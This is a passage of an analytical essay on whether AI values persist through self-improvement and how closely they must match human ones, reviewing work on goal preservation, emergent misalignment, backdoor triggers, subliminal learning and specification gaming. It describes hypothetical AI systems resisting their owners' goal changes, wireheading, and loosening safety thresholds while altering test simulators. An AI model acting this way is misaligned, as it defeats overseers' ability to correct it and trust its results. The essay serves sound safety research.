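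How serious this danger is depends on why a system has its values. If it simply wants people to flourish, as Hume's view allows, learning how it came to want this need not change anything. Few parents love their children less after learning how natural selection shaped that love. But if its goal is to do whatever is right, and it protects people only because it believes that is right, it could lose its concern for them if a single argument changed that belief. A superintelligence open to argument could therefore abandon good values as well as correct bad ones.

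### What language models appear to prefer

Bostrom's and Petersen's papers predate today's large language models, which acquire much of their ability from human writing. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) tested whether such models have anything like a consistent set of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then presented pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, to 23 models and required them to choose one outcome from each pair.

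To find out whether the choices fitted a single scale, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average, the model chooses each half the time. If both variances are 1, an outcome that is one point ahead wins about 76% of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins about 92%. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more the model resembles an agent with consistent preferences.

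The formula worked better for larger models. The largest models also contradicted themselves less often, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in under 1% of cases, compared with 25% for random choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

The models had a strange mixture of preferences. More capable models were more strongly opposed to AI systems gaining power by force, but also more reluctant to have their own values changed. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models also had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because companies train them on much the same data. A Kantian would expect capable systems to converge, but presumably not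 on valuing people's lives differently by nationality.

Critics doubt that the experiment measured values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the answers models gave with and without a neutral option. When the models had to express a preference, their answers ranked countries, much as they had for Mazeika and colleagues. The paper concludes that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question. Someone who cares equally about two countries but has to pick one may always pick the same one, and a researcher could mistake this habit for a real preference.

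Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test of consistency. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if its preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models passed.

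| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest did worse than the middle one both times. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. But the test is very strict. A model fails if it chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48%, even if its preference rises everywhere else, so a score of 58.6% does not mean the other answers were chaotic.

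Consistent answers might also have little to do with behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that the choices of seven newer models fit a single scale, which predicted 94.4% of choices not used to fit it. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

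The models may still have preferences that matter. A conscientious translator would work equally hard for any acceptable client, and she would also score about 50%. The models did do worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals. Still, a ranking that has no effect on effort differs from the kind of final goal Bostrom had in mind.

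Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, reached a similar result when they asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various things. No single scale of value could account for the answers. This inconsistency matters if builders hope that an AI will learn people's values and act on them.

### What training on human text shows

The success of language models casts doubt on Bostrom's suggestion that simple goals are easier to create than human-like ones, which is one reason to expect alien goals, at least for AI of this kind. Builders now start with a system that has already absorbed a great deal about what people care about, rather than writing a goal into an empty machine. It would be difficult to turn such a system into something whose only goal was to make paperclips.

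But this does not show that intelligence brings human values with it. The models acquire their abilities and any human values from the same text, so the two would tend to increase together even if neither caused the other. To separate the effect of intelligence from that of the text, researchers would need to train equally capable systems on very different material, such as the writings of societies with opposed moral views. If the systems still ended up with the same values, that would be evidence against the premise that intelligence and values are independent.

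The study that comes closest to such a test suggests the opposite. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, a group of people who deliberate to reach agreement on contested questions. The model became less politically biased, even in situations the training had not covered. If its abilities stayed roughly the same, the retraining changed its values without changing its intelligence, as we would expect if the independence premise is true. The same technique could presumably give a model worse values just as easily.

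## Whether values stay the same through repeated self-improvement

If retraining can change a model's values without much affecting its abilities, the systems at the end of an intelligence explosion may have different values from the first one. The persistence premise treats bad values as stable over later generations of AI and good ones as fragile. Although this can seem inconsistent and conveniently pessimistic, there are serious arguments for both stability and fragility, and they are compatible.

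### Why an agent would protect its goals

The argument for stability comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, who held that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, and a system that has one tries to make the expected number as high as possible. The argument is short:

1. A system chooses between options by working out how well each would serve the goals it has now.
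2. Whether to let its goals change is a choice like any other.
3. A later version with different goals would usually do less for the present ones.
4. Other things being equal, the system will therefore keep its goals as they are.

Suppose an AI system cares only about how much forest there is, and expects to plant 100 hectares if nobody interferes. Its owners want to change its goal to building houses, after which it would plant about 5 hectares, where trees helped to sell a house. The system has to decide before the change, while it still cares only about forest, so it compares 100 hectares with 5 and tries to keep its goal, even if the result might be excellent by the new standard. It would resist even if keeping its owners' programmers out used up money that could have planted 30 hectares, because it would still plant 70.

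Bostrom calls this aim goal-content integrity. He applies it only to final goals, since the forest system would switch from oaks to pines if the oaks kept dying. He thinks that for software it is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any one copy if the others have the same final goals.

The reasoning that leads a system to protect its goal can also lead it to give that goal up. Suppose a developer offers to plant 150 hectares at once if the forest system agrees to change its goal next year, before it has planted anything itself. Accepting brings 150 hectares now and about 5 later, while refusing brings 100, so the system should accept. Any offer above 95 hectares would be enough. But the system would also have to consider what it might do after the change. If it would then fell 60 hectares for houses, the total would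 drop to 95 and it should refuse.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives similar cases. A very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a change that kept some of its goals rather than be destroyed. The argument therefore predicts how a system will judge a change to its goals, and that it will usually, but not always, reject one.

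Bostrom adds several other reasons why a system might change its goals. It may make keeping its word a final goal and let others inspect its code, because they may otherwise refuse to deal with it. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it may delete part of a complicated utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. A more aggressive case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a system that makes itself value revenge, even when revenge harms it, and shows this to its enemies so that they leave it alone.

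Omohundro calls the exceptions rare and artificial. That may be true of a system that dominates everyone else, but systems that had to bargain with many equals could gain a lot from changing their goals to seem trustworthy. This might help people, because a system that really adopted keeping its agreements as a final goal would, by the argument for goal preservation, try to preserve that goal too, even after it became strong enough to cheat. It would be hard, though, to tell a real change from a pretended one.

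### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that a system has explicit goals, that these goals are about the world rather than the system's own internal scores, and that the system can foresee what a change to itself would do.

A system can't protect a goal that it can't identify. In his talk, Omohundro accepts that the first self-improving systems may have goals buried in an algorithm. He expects them to make these goals explicit, because their later versions will also modify themselves and will need a clear statement of what they are supposed to serve. But making a goal explicit may change it. If the forest system has also learned to leave farmland alone, and nobody has noticed, it might record its goal only as "more forest", and a successor given that goal might plant trees over the farms.

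Today's language models have no utility function written down. Zhou and Ackerman also found that models' stated preferences hardly affected the quality of their work, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to them.

The condition about the world matters because, without it, a system could take a shortcut. Omohundro imagines a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to win games, it has a reason to keep the count accurate, but if its goal is to make the count as high as possible, it can stop playing and add to the number directly.

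Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the conditions about foresight and the world into theorems. In one of their models, an agent chooses two things on every turn: an action in the world, and the utility function it will have on the next turn. Each turn has a utility u between 0 and 1, and later turns count for less, so the value of a future is

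V = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 on every turn is worth 10 in total, and a utility of 0.5 on every turn is worth 5.

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a program. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it has been averaging a utility of 0.5 a turn, and that after using the command it would play carelessly and average only 0.05 by its original standard. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future. The table shows the value three kinds of agent would put on each option, counted from the next turn.

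| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for how the change would alter its actions | 5 | 0.5 | Keep |

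Everitt and colleagues prove that rewriting its goal in this way is an optimal choice for the hedonistic agent. It might then act only to survive and keep its perfect score, and people might find it hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't account for how changing itself affects its later actions, so it might accidentally ruin its own goal.

They also prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only ever turn into agents that choose just as well by the original function. Choosing a next version that did worse by that function would itself score worse, so the agent would not do it. The next version therefore chooses optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to each version after it.

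Everitt and colleagues describe part of this result as nearly tautological. The result also relies on strong assumptions, including that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. The theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, because that would leave the utility function unchanged.

Preserving the original values would also have drawbacks. If the designers tried to correct a mistake in the original function, a realistic agent would resist. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, and the goal changed as it learned, it might modify itself to stop learning.

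### Why wanting to keep values is not enough

Even a realistic agent may knowingly risk its goals for a large enough gain in ability. Suppose the forest system, which can plant 100 hectares by itself, could build a much more capable successor. The successor would plant 1,000 hectares if it shared the goal and 5 if it didn't. Building it would increase the expected area planted if the chance that it shared the goal were above about 9.5%. A system that simply maximises the expected area of forest should therefore build the successor even if there were a 90% chance that it wouldn't share the goal.

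A more cautious system, or one with better odds in mind, would want to check its successor first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like tiles in a repeating pattern. The most straightforward way to design such agents fails for a reason that comes from mathematical logic. The problem is known as the Löbian obstacle, and it arises roughly as follows:

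1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything a more intelligent system will do, so it has to approve the successor's way of reasoning as a whole.
3. It would like to argue that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe, and that whatever T proves is true.
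4. To use this argument, it must prove within T that, for any given statement, if T proves the statement, then the statement is true.
5. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove this about a statement only if T can already prove the statement itself.
6. If T could vouch for all its own proofs, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

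The agent thus cannot fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it trusts its own proofs whenever it acts. It could approve a successor that used a weaker formal system, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one. Each generation would be more intelligent but able to prove less, until the formal system could not be weakened any further.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle, but said that they had only partly solved the underlying puzzles. An agent allowed to trust its successors too easily may never act, a problem that *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will certainly press it, so it can wait. Tomorrow's version reasons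 the same way, and no version ever presses the button. In the paper's formal model, simple approaches either allow this mistake or prevent the agent from approving even obviously safe rewrites.

The obstacle matters much less if a system doesn't require proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), developers of working systems have dropped this requirement. They test changes statistically instead, often on outside benchmarks, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a system from running tests on its successor.

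But tests leave some risk with each change, and that risk accumulates. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining a system's values, a million independent changes have about a 63% chance of ruining them at least once. A proof was attractive because it seemed to reduce the risk to zero, at least within the mathematical model of the system. Benchmarks also mostly measure what a system can do, so a successor might pass every programming test and still have quite different values.

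One way to stop the risk from adding up is to limit the total. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents an architecture in which every change has to pass a statistical check that counts against a fixed error budget. If the budget were 1%, for instance, the first change might use half of it, the next a quarter, and so on, so the total would never exceed 1% however many changes followed. This protection requires the underlying model to stay frozen, and the agent can modify only the surrounding software and a small component that steers the model. The checks can then select only among behaviours that the frozen model already produces. An intelligence explosion would presumably need much larger changes, and the checks would still cover only what somebody had thought to measure.

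### Goals that lose their meaning

A system that copies its goal perfectly can still lose it if the goal depends on a picture of the world that turns out to be wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Then it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined and may not appear at all. The agent can keep every word of its goal, but it has to decide what the words now refer to before it can act.

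De Blanc proposed a way to translate such goals and tried it on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions.

His method looks for the translation between the two models that comes closest to making them interchangeable. If the agent takes a position in the new model, translates it into the old one, works out what a step to the left or right would do, and translates the answer back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict roughly the same observations. A computer search started from random translations and gradually improved them. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched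 the ends of the old one, and the new middle position was split about equally between the two old inner positions.

The method works for this agent, which still goes to the right-hand end. But if its goal had been to stand one step to the left of that end, the same translation would give full marks to the matching new position and about half marks to the middle of the corridor. If the better position took effort to reach, the agent might settle for the middle, which would not have satisfied its original goal at all.

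de Blanc says that his method is improvised, works only for one class of models, and would take far too much computation for large ones. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining an agent's goal in terms of what it perceives, since this does not change when its theories do. But that brings back the chess robot's shortcut, because the agent may then try to control its perceptions instead of the world.

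The values people care about may need this kind of translation. A system whose goal is to prevent human deaths might learn how to scan a brain and run a copy of it on a computer. If the scan destroys the body, then under the system's theory of minds this might count as a death, a change of location, or something the old theory had no word for. The system might try to keep its original goal and still have to choose an answer. A hundred years of scientific discovery might require many such choices, and an intelligence explosion could compress them into a short time.

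### What 99% fidelity adds up to

Small losses of this sort accumulate. If each generation of AI systems passes on its values with 99% fidelity, about 37% remains after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Fidelity of 99.9% would leave about 90%, and fidelity of 95% would leave less than 1%. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations at 10% each, after which 99% fidelity would leave about 61%.

The meaning of the 37% figure depends on what "99% fidelity" means. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its values intact, the lineage has a 37% chance of keeping them all. If each generation instead loses 1% of the values it received, the last one will have about 37% of the original values. How much harm an incomplete set of values would do is a separate question. Both calculations assume that errors are independent and never corrected, and there are good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

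The risks in different generations may not be independent. All the generations might use the same training method, so if it worked for one, it would probably work for the rest. In the extreme case where the only danger is a 1% chance that the method has a fatal flaw, the lineage has a 99% chance of keeping its values, however long it continues. The risk might also shrink as systems become better at checking their successors. If it started at 1% and halved with each generation, the chance of keeping the values forever would be about 98%.

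But errors can also depend on one another in a way that prevents recovery. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement might allow a single unaligned AI, meaning one with the wrong goals, to deliberately corrupt all later ones.

Correction can make just as much difference, even if it usually fails. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of losing the right values, but whenever they are missing, there is a 20% chance that someone restores them in the next generation. After 100 generations, the system has about a 95% chance of having the right values. If the chance of restoring them is only 1%, that falls to about 57%.

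But whoever carries out the repair needs a record of the original values, a way to notice the fault, and enough power over the system to change it. The record is easy to keep, because computers can store a document or an old model without loss for as long as people look after it. It would be harder to tell whether a much more intelligent system still interpreted that record the same way. People may also lack the power to change a superintelligence that resists being changed, as in the control premise.

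### How values can be both stable and unstable

The arguments about the persistence premise do not contradict each other, because the argument about goal preservation concerns what a capable system would try to do, while those about proofs, translation and copying errors concern whether it would succeed. Whether success or failure would be good depends on what the system valued to begin with.

| Starting values | Later systems preserve them | They change and nobody corrects them | Someone reliably corrects them |
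|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Stay good | Probably lost | Stay good |
| Bad | Stay bad | Change, but probably not into good ones | Become good |

If an AI's values stay the same through repeated self-improvement, bad initial values become permanent, but if its values change, good ones are lost. Safety therefore requires either good values and a way to preserve them, or a reliable way to correct the AI's values. Random change could in principle turn bad values into good ones, but it would be unwise to rely on this, especially if only a small share of possible values are good, which is a premise of the argument about displacement.

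The same lineage could also be unstable at first and stable later. Early systems may not understand themselves well enough to protect their goals, while their successors might become very good at doing so. If each of the first 20 generations had a 1% chance of losing the original values and later ones made no errors, the lineage would have about an 82% chance of keeping them. In the other 18% of cases, the later systems would preserve whatever mistaken values they inherited. The result would be lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and can hardly be changed, but with values the builders did not choose.

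Preserving a system's goals conflicts with keeping them open to correction, which complicates the obvious response of aiming for both. Everitt and colleagues found that a system that protected its goals perfectly would resist its makers' attempts to fix a mistake. But if a system accepted correction from anyone, it could lose good values to the first person who wanted to replace them. Builders might try to make accepting correction from the right people one of the goals the system preserves, which would give it a reason to pass this goal on to its successors. The system would still have to work out who the right people were, and it might find it easier to persuade them not to correct it than to accept a correction.

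Perfect preservation of values can also conflict with self-government. If a superintelligence kept exactly the values people had given it, later generations would have to live with those values even if they no longer agreed with them. So for anyone who cares about self-government, keeping the system open to correction is part of a good outcome as well as a safeguard against mistakes.

### What experiments on language models show

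The arguments from 2008 to 2016 were mostly about hypothetical agents with neat utility functions. Experiments on language models now give some idea of how training changes values and passes them on, though these models are far less capable than the agents in those arguments.

A small change in training can have much wider effects than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

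The insecure code alone doesn't explain the wider change. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the resulting model did not show that change. Apparently the misaligned model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise.

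If values can shift together like this, a lineage may not lose them gradually, 1% at a time. Many generations might pass without trouble until a change that seemed to concern only programming altered much of what the system cared about. The experiment with the trigger shows that such a large shift may be no easier to notice than a small one.

Values can also pass from one model to another through material that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output in the wrong format and trained a second copy of the same original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before the training. Similarly, a model trained on numbers from a misaligned model started to give misaligned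 answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different original models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain the effect. If two models start from the same internal settings, a small enough step of training one on any output of the other moves its settings towards the other's, or at least not away from them.

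If a company builds each AI system from the previous one and trains it partly on that system's output, good values may carry over with little effort. Bad values may carry over just as easily, and nobody could find them by reading the training data. Starting afresh with a different model stops values from being passed on this way, but the company then has to instil the good ones again.

Training on AI output can also reduce variety. Zhang and colleagues review research from 2024 on model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from text that earlier ones produced, and the range of their output narrows. Rare views can disappear by chance. If 1% of texts express some unusual view, a random sample of 200 texts has about a 13% chance of containing none that do. A model that learned only from that sample would have no direct way to recover the view, and neither would its successors.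 Real training sets are vastly larger, and the research concerned the quality and variety of text rather than values. But it suggests that fresh human writing may act as a correction, because it gives every generation something to learn from that has not passed through the previous one.

Zhang and colleagues also find that AI systems are still poor at correcting themselves. The gains from revising their own work usually run out after a few rounds, and without outside feedback their answers sometimes get worse. This weakens the hope that a lineage will notice and repair its own faults, though checking an answer differs in many ways from checking one's values.

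Repair by people looks more promising, at least when they know what to repair. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in models that had become misaligned in the way Betley and colleagues described. These models did not try to prevent the repair, but later ones might, since language models in some experiments have acted to keep their values when they expected training to change them.

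All these experiments cover a step or two of inheritance, while the argument about the singularity may involve dozens. Failure rates too small to show up in a short test can still matter over a long lineage. Suppose researchers pass values from one model to another 100 separate times and never see a failure. This would happen about 90% of the time if each transfer had a 99.9% chance of success, and about 37% of the time if the chance were only 99%. The researchers could not confidently tell the two rates apart, yet over 100 generations a lineage would probably keep its values at the higher rate and lose them at the lower one.

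## How closely an AI's values would have to match human ones

When small errors build up over many generations of AI, the last system may have values that are mostly right but incomplete. According to the narrow-target premise, humans would still lose most of what they value. The premise implies the same for a first system whose builders got almost everything right.

### Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile

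In *Value is Fragile*, the best-known statement of the premise, Yudkowsky argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values, but no dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Every moment would be excellent, but most people would consider that future a terrible waste. He doesn't expect other minds to develop a taste for novelty by themselves. He thinks most goal-directed systems would explore only as long as exploring was useful, and then stick with the best option they had found.

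Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind might value the feelings that come with discovery, love and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends, so it would produce only the feelings. Or a system might value everything except conscious experience, and make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether the second case is possible.

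Yudkowsky would welcome a future of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, and he says that only some omissions would destroy all value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) reports the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of differing slightly from human values. Elsewhere Yudkowsky seems to go further, suggesting that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly. The examples don't support this broader claim. They make it plausible that some errors are fatal, but the narrow-target premise requires most of the likely errors to be fatal.

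### Why nobody has written human values down

Muehlhauser and Helm explain why such errors would be easy to make. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles you give it, to the letter and throughout the universe. If you tell it that only pleasure matters, it will fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the same moment. They suspect that every moral theory proposed so far would lead to something people didn't want, though they acknowledge that they can't show this for every theory.

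People may also know too little about their own values to describe them. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the men to explain their choice. Few noticed, and some praised features of the woman they had rejected. One man said he liked her smile, although the woman he had chosen looked solemn.

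Even pleasure is complicated. Neuroscientists increasingly think that it is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine with the goal of maximising human pleasure in this sense could add the gloss to any experience.

This evidence suggests that anyone who tried to write down human values would do it badly. It doesn't show that a slightly wrong description would be disastrous, because complexity and fragility are different. A telephone number is simple but fragile, since one wrong digit connects you to a stranger. A city map is complex, but you can usually still find your way if it leaves out a street.

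### When leaving something out is ruinous

A small example shows what fragility depends on. Suppose a superintelligence has 10 units of resources to divide among four goods: health, friendship, knowledge and freedom. Each unit produces one unit of any good. The system's builders forgot about freedom, so the system divides all 10 units equally among the other three.

If the total value is the product of the four amounts, the best division is 2.5 units each, which gives 2.5⁴ ≈ 39. The system produces 3.33 units of three goods and none of the fourth, so its total is zero. If the total value is instead the sum of the four square roots, the best division is still 2.5 units each, which gives 4 × √2.5 ≈ 6.32. The system's division then gives 3 × √3.33 ≈ 5.48, about 87% of the best total.

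The system makes the same mistake in both cases, but the cases differ in whether people think the goods are worth anything without one another. Consciousness may well work like a factor in a product, because a friendship that nobody experiences seems to be worth nothing. Music is probably more like a term in a sum, because a world without it would be poorer but people could still live good lives there.

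It also matters whether a system leaves out a good or merely undervalues it. In the table, the system divides its resources in proportion to the weight it gives each good.

| Weight on freedom, compared with each other good | Share of the best total if value is a product | Share of the best total if value is a sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 85% | 99% |
| One-tenth | 28% | 94% |
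| One-hundredth | 3% | 89% |
| None | 0% | 87% |

Even if value is a product, a system could give freedom half the proper weight and lose only 15% of the value. The premise is much more plausible for values an AI lacks entirely than for values it weights wrongly.

### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied omissions more generally. Their model makes these assumptions:

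1. The world has several attributes that people care about, and people always prefer more of each.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
3. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
4. A machine has a fixed objective that rewards only some of the attributes.
5. The machine pushes this objective as high as it will go.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the machine's objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final.

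Both versions of the four-goods example have this result, since freedom falls to zero in each, but people lose everything in one and 13% in the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state need not be bad.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states at least as good as u must be compact, that is, bounded and including its own boundary. Second, some attribute that the machine's objective omits must have a low enough minimum. If both hold, a machine with any incomplete objective will eventually push people's utility down to u or below, however low u is.

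If a clean environment replaces freedom in the example, the total depends heavily on the floor. Each unit of clean environment adds one unit to the total, while the other three goods still count by their square roots. The environment can also fall below zero, and each unit of damage frees one more unit of resources for the other goods. If the machine can do no damage, the total is about 5.5, as before. If it can do 10 units of damage, the total is about −2.3, and if it can do 100, about −82.

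The theorem therefore doesn't establish how bad an omission would be in practice. That depends on how far the omitted thing can fall, and some things humans value can fall very far. A society without music lacks one good thing, but a society whose members are in constant agony may be worse than no society at all.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. If the machine leaves the omitted attributes exactly as they are, every gain on a suitable objective is a gain for people. This is hard because the builders would have to protect things they had forgotten. People can also revise the objective at regular intervals. This reliably improves matters if the machine wastes nothing, if the objective always covers what matters most at the time, and if the world doesn't change faster than people can respond. An intelligence explosion might change the world too quickly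 for people to respond, and a system that protected its goals might prevent the revisions.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Builders could try to avoid omissions by describing what they want in more detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to work out how much detail this would take.

One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. A capable system might therefore loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, which would risk a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent system would be much safer, because nobody would accept its changes. Engineers can forbid any trick they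 have thought of, but there may be too many to think of in advance.

Marklund and colleagues consider goals that are fixed and that judge only outcomes. Under their assumptions, a safe goal must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D, where D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

Here t is the lowest acceptable value for the outcome the system brings about, and q is roughly the value to expect from a system that optimises an arbitrary goal. D is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer and so take more information to find. Each outcome has some chance of being one that a capable system could bring about, and p is the highest of these chances. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes are possible, so if p is small, the goal has to identify many acceptable outcomes as alternatives.

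With illustrative values of 0.5 for t and 0.001 for q, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many phone photos. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, and not directly on how long it takes to describe one. D would reach terabytes only if acceptable outcomes were almost unimaginably rare, which is close to what the narrow-target premise was supposed to establish.

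The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In a second version, Marklund and colleagues sort outcomes into groups, and a system can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. Human values are more regular than either version assumes, since someone who learns that you would hate to freeze to death can guess how you feel about drowning. Marklund and colleagues leave richer kinds of generalisation to future work. Until somebody studies them, the theorem mostly shows how irregular human values would have to be for an AI to need to match them so closely.

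### Whether humans would pass the same test

Humans also differ from one another in their values. In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith asks whether a thesis as strong as Yudkowsky's would imply that most humans' values are unacceptable too.

The usual theoretical argument for fragility is that two sets of values can agree in ordinary life but diverge when someone pursues each as far as possible. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. Both would give painkillers to a patient in pain. But if each had complete control of the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss, and the negative utilitarian would leave it empty.

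This argument applies however small the initial difference in values is. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one in which machines gave people wonderful experiences without contact with reality. Yudkowsky thinks such futures would contain almost nothing of worth, so by his standard these friends would be as bad as a paperclip maximiser if they had enough power. You couldn't even trust your future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, but he thinks avoiding it requires modifying the argument for fragility or adding a further claim about humans.

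One such claim is that humans would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. A better reply may be that people mostly differ in how much weight they give to things, while an AI might leave something out altogether, which can make an enormous difference, as the four-goods example shows. Carlsmith's friends seem to be an exception, because they appear to give contact with reality no weight at all. The reply might also be good news about AI, since a system that learned from human writing might give at least some weight to most things people value.

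*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a post about building AI that resembles the human brain, sets a less demanding standard. It argues that sufficiently human-like machines can probably bring about a good future if humans can, and that there was never much hope if humans can't. On this view, an AI needs values within the range of decent human ones, not an exact copy of anyone's. The machines would still need good social motives, and the post treats how to program these as an unsolved problem.

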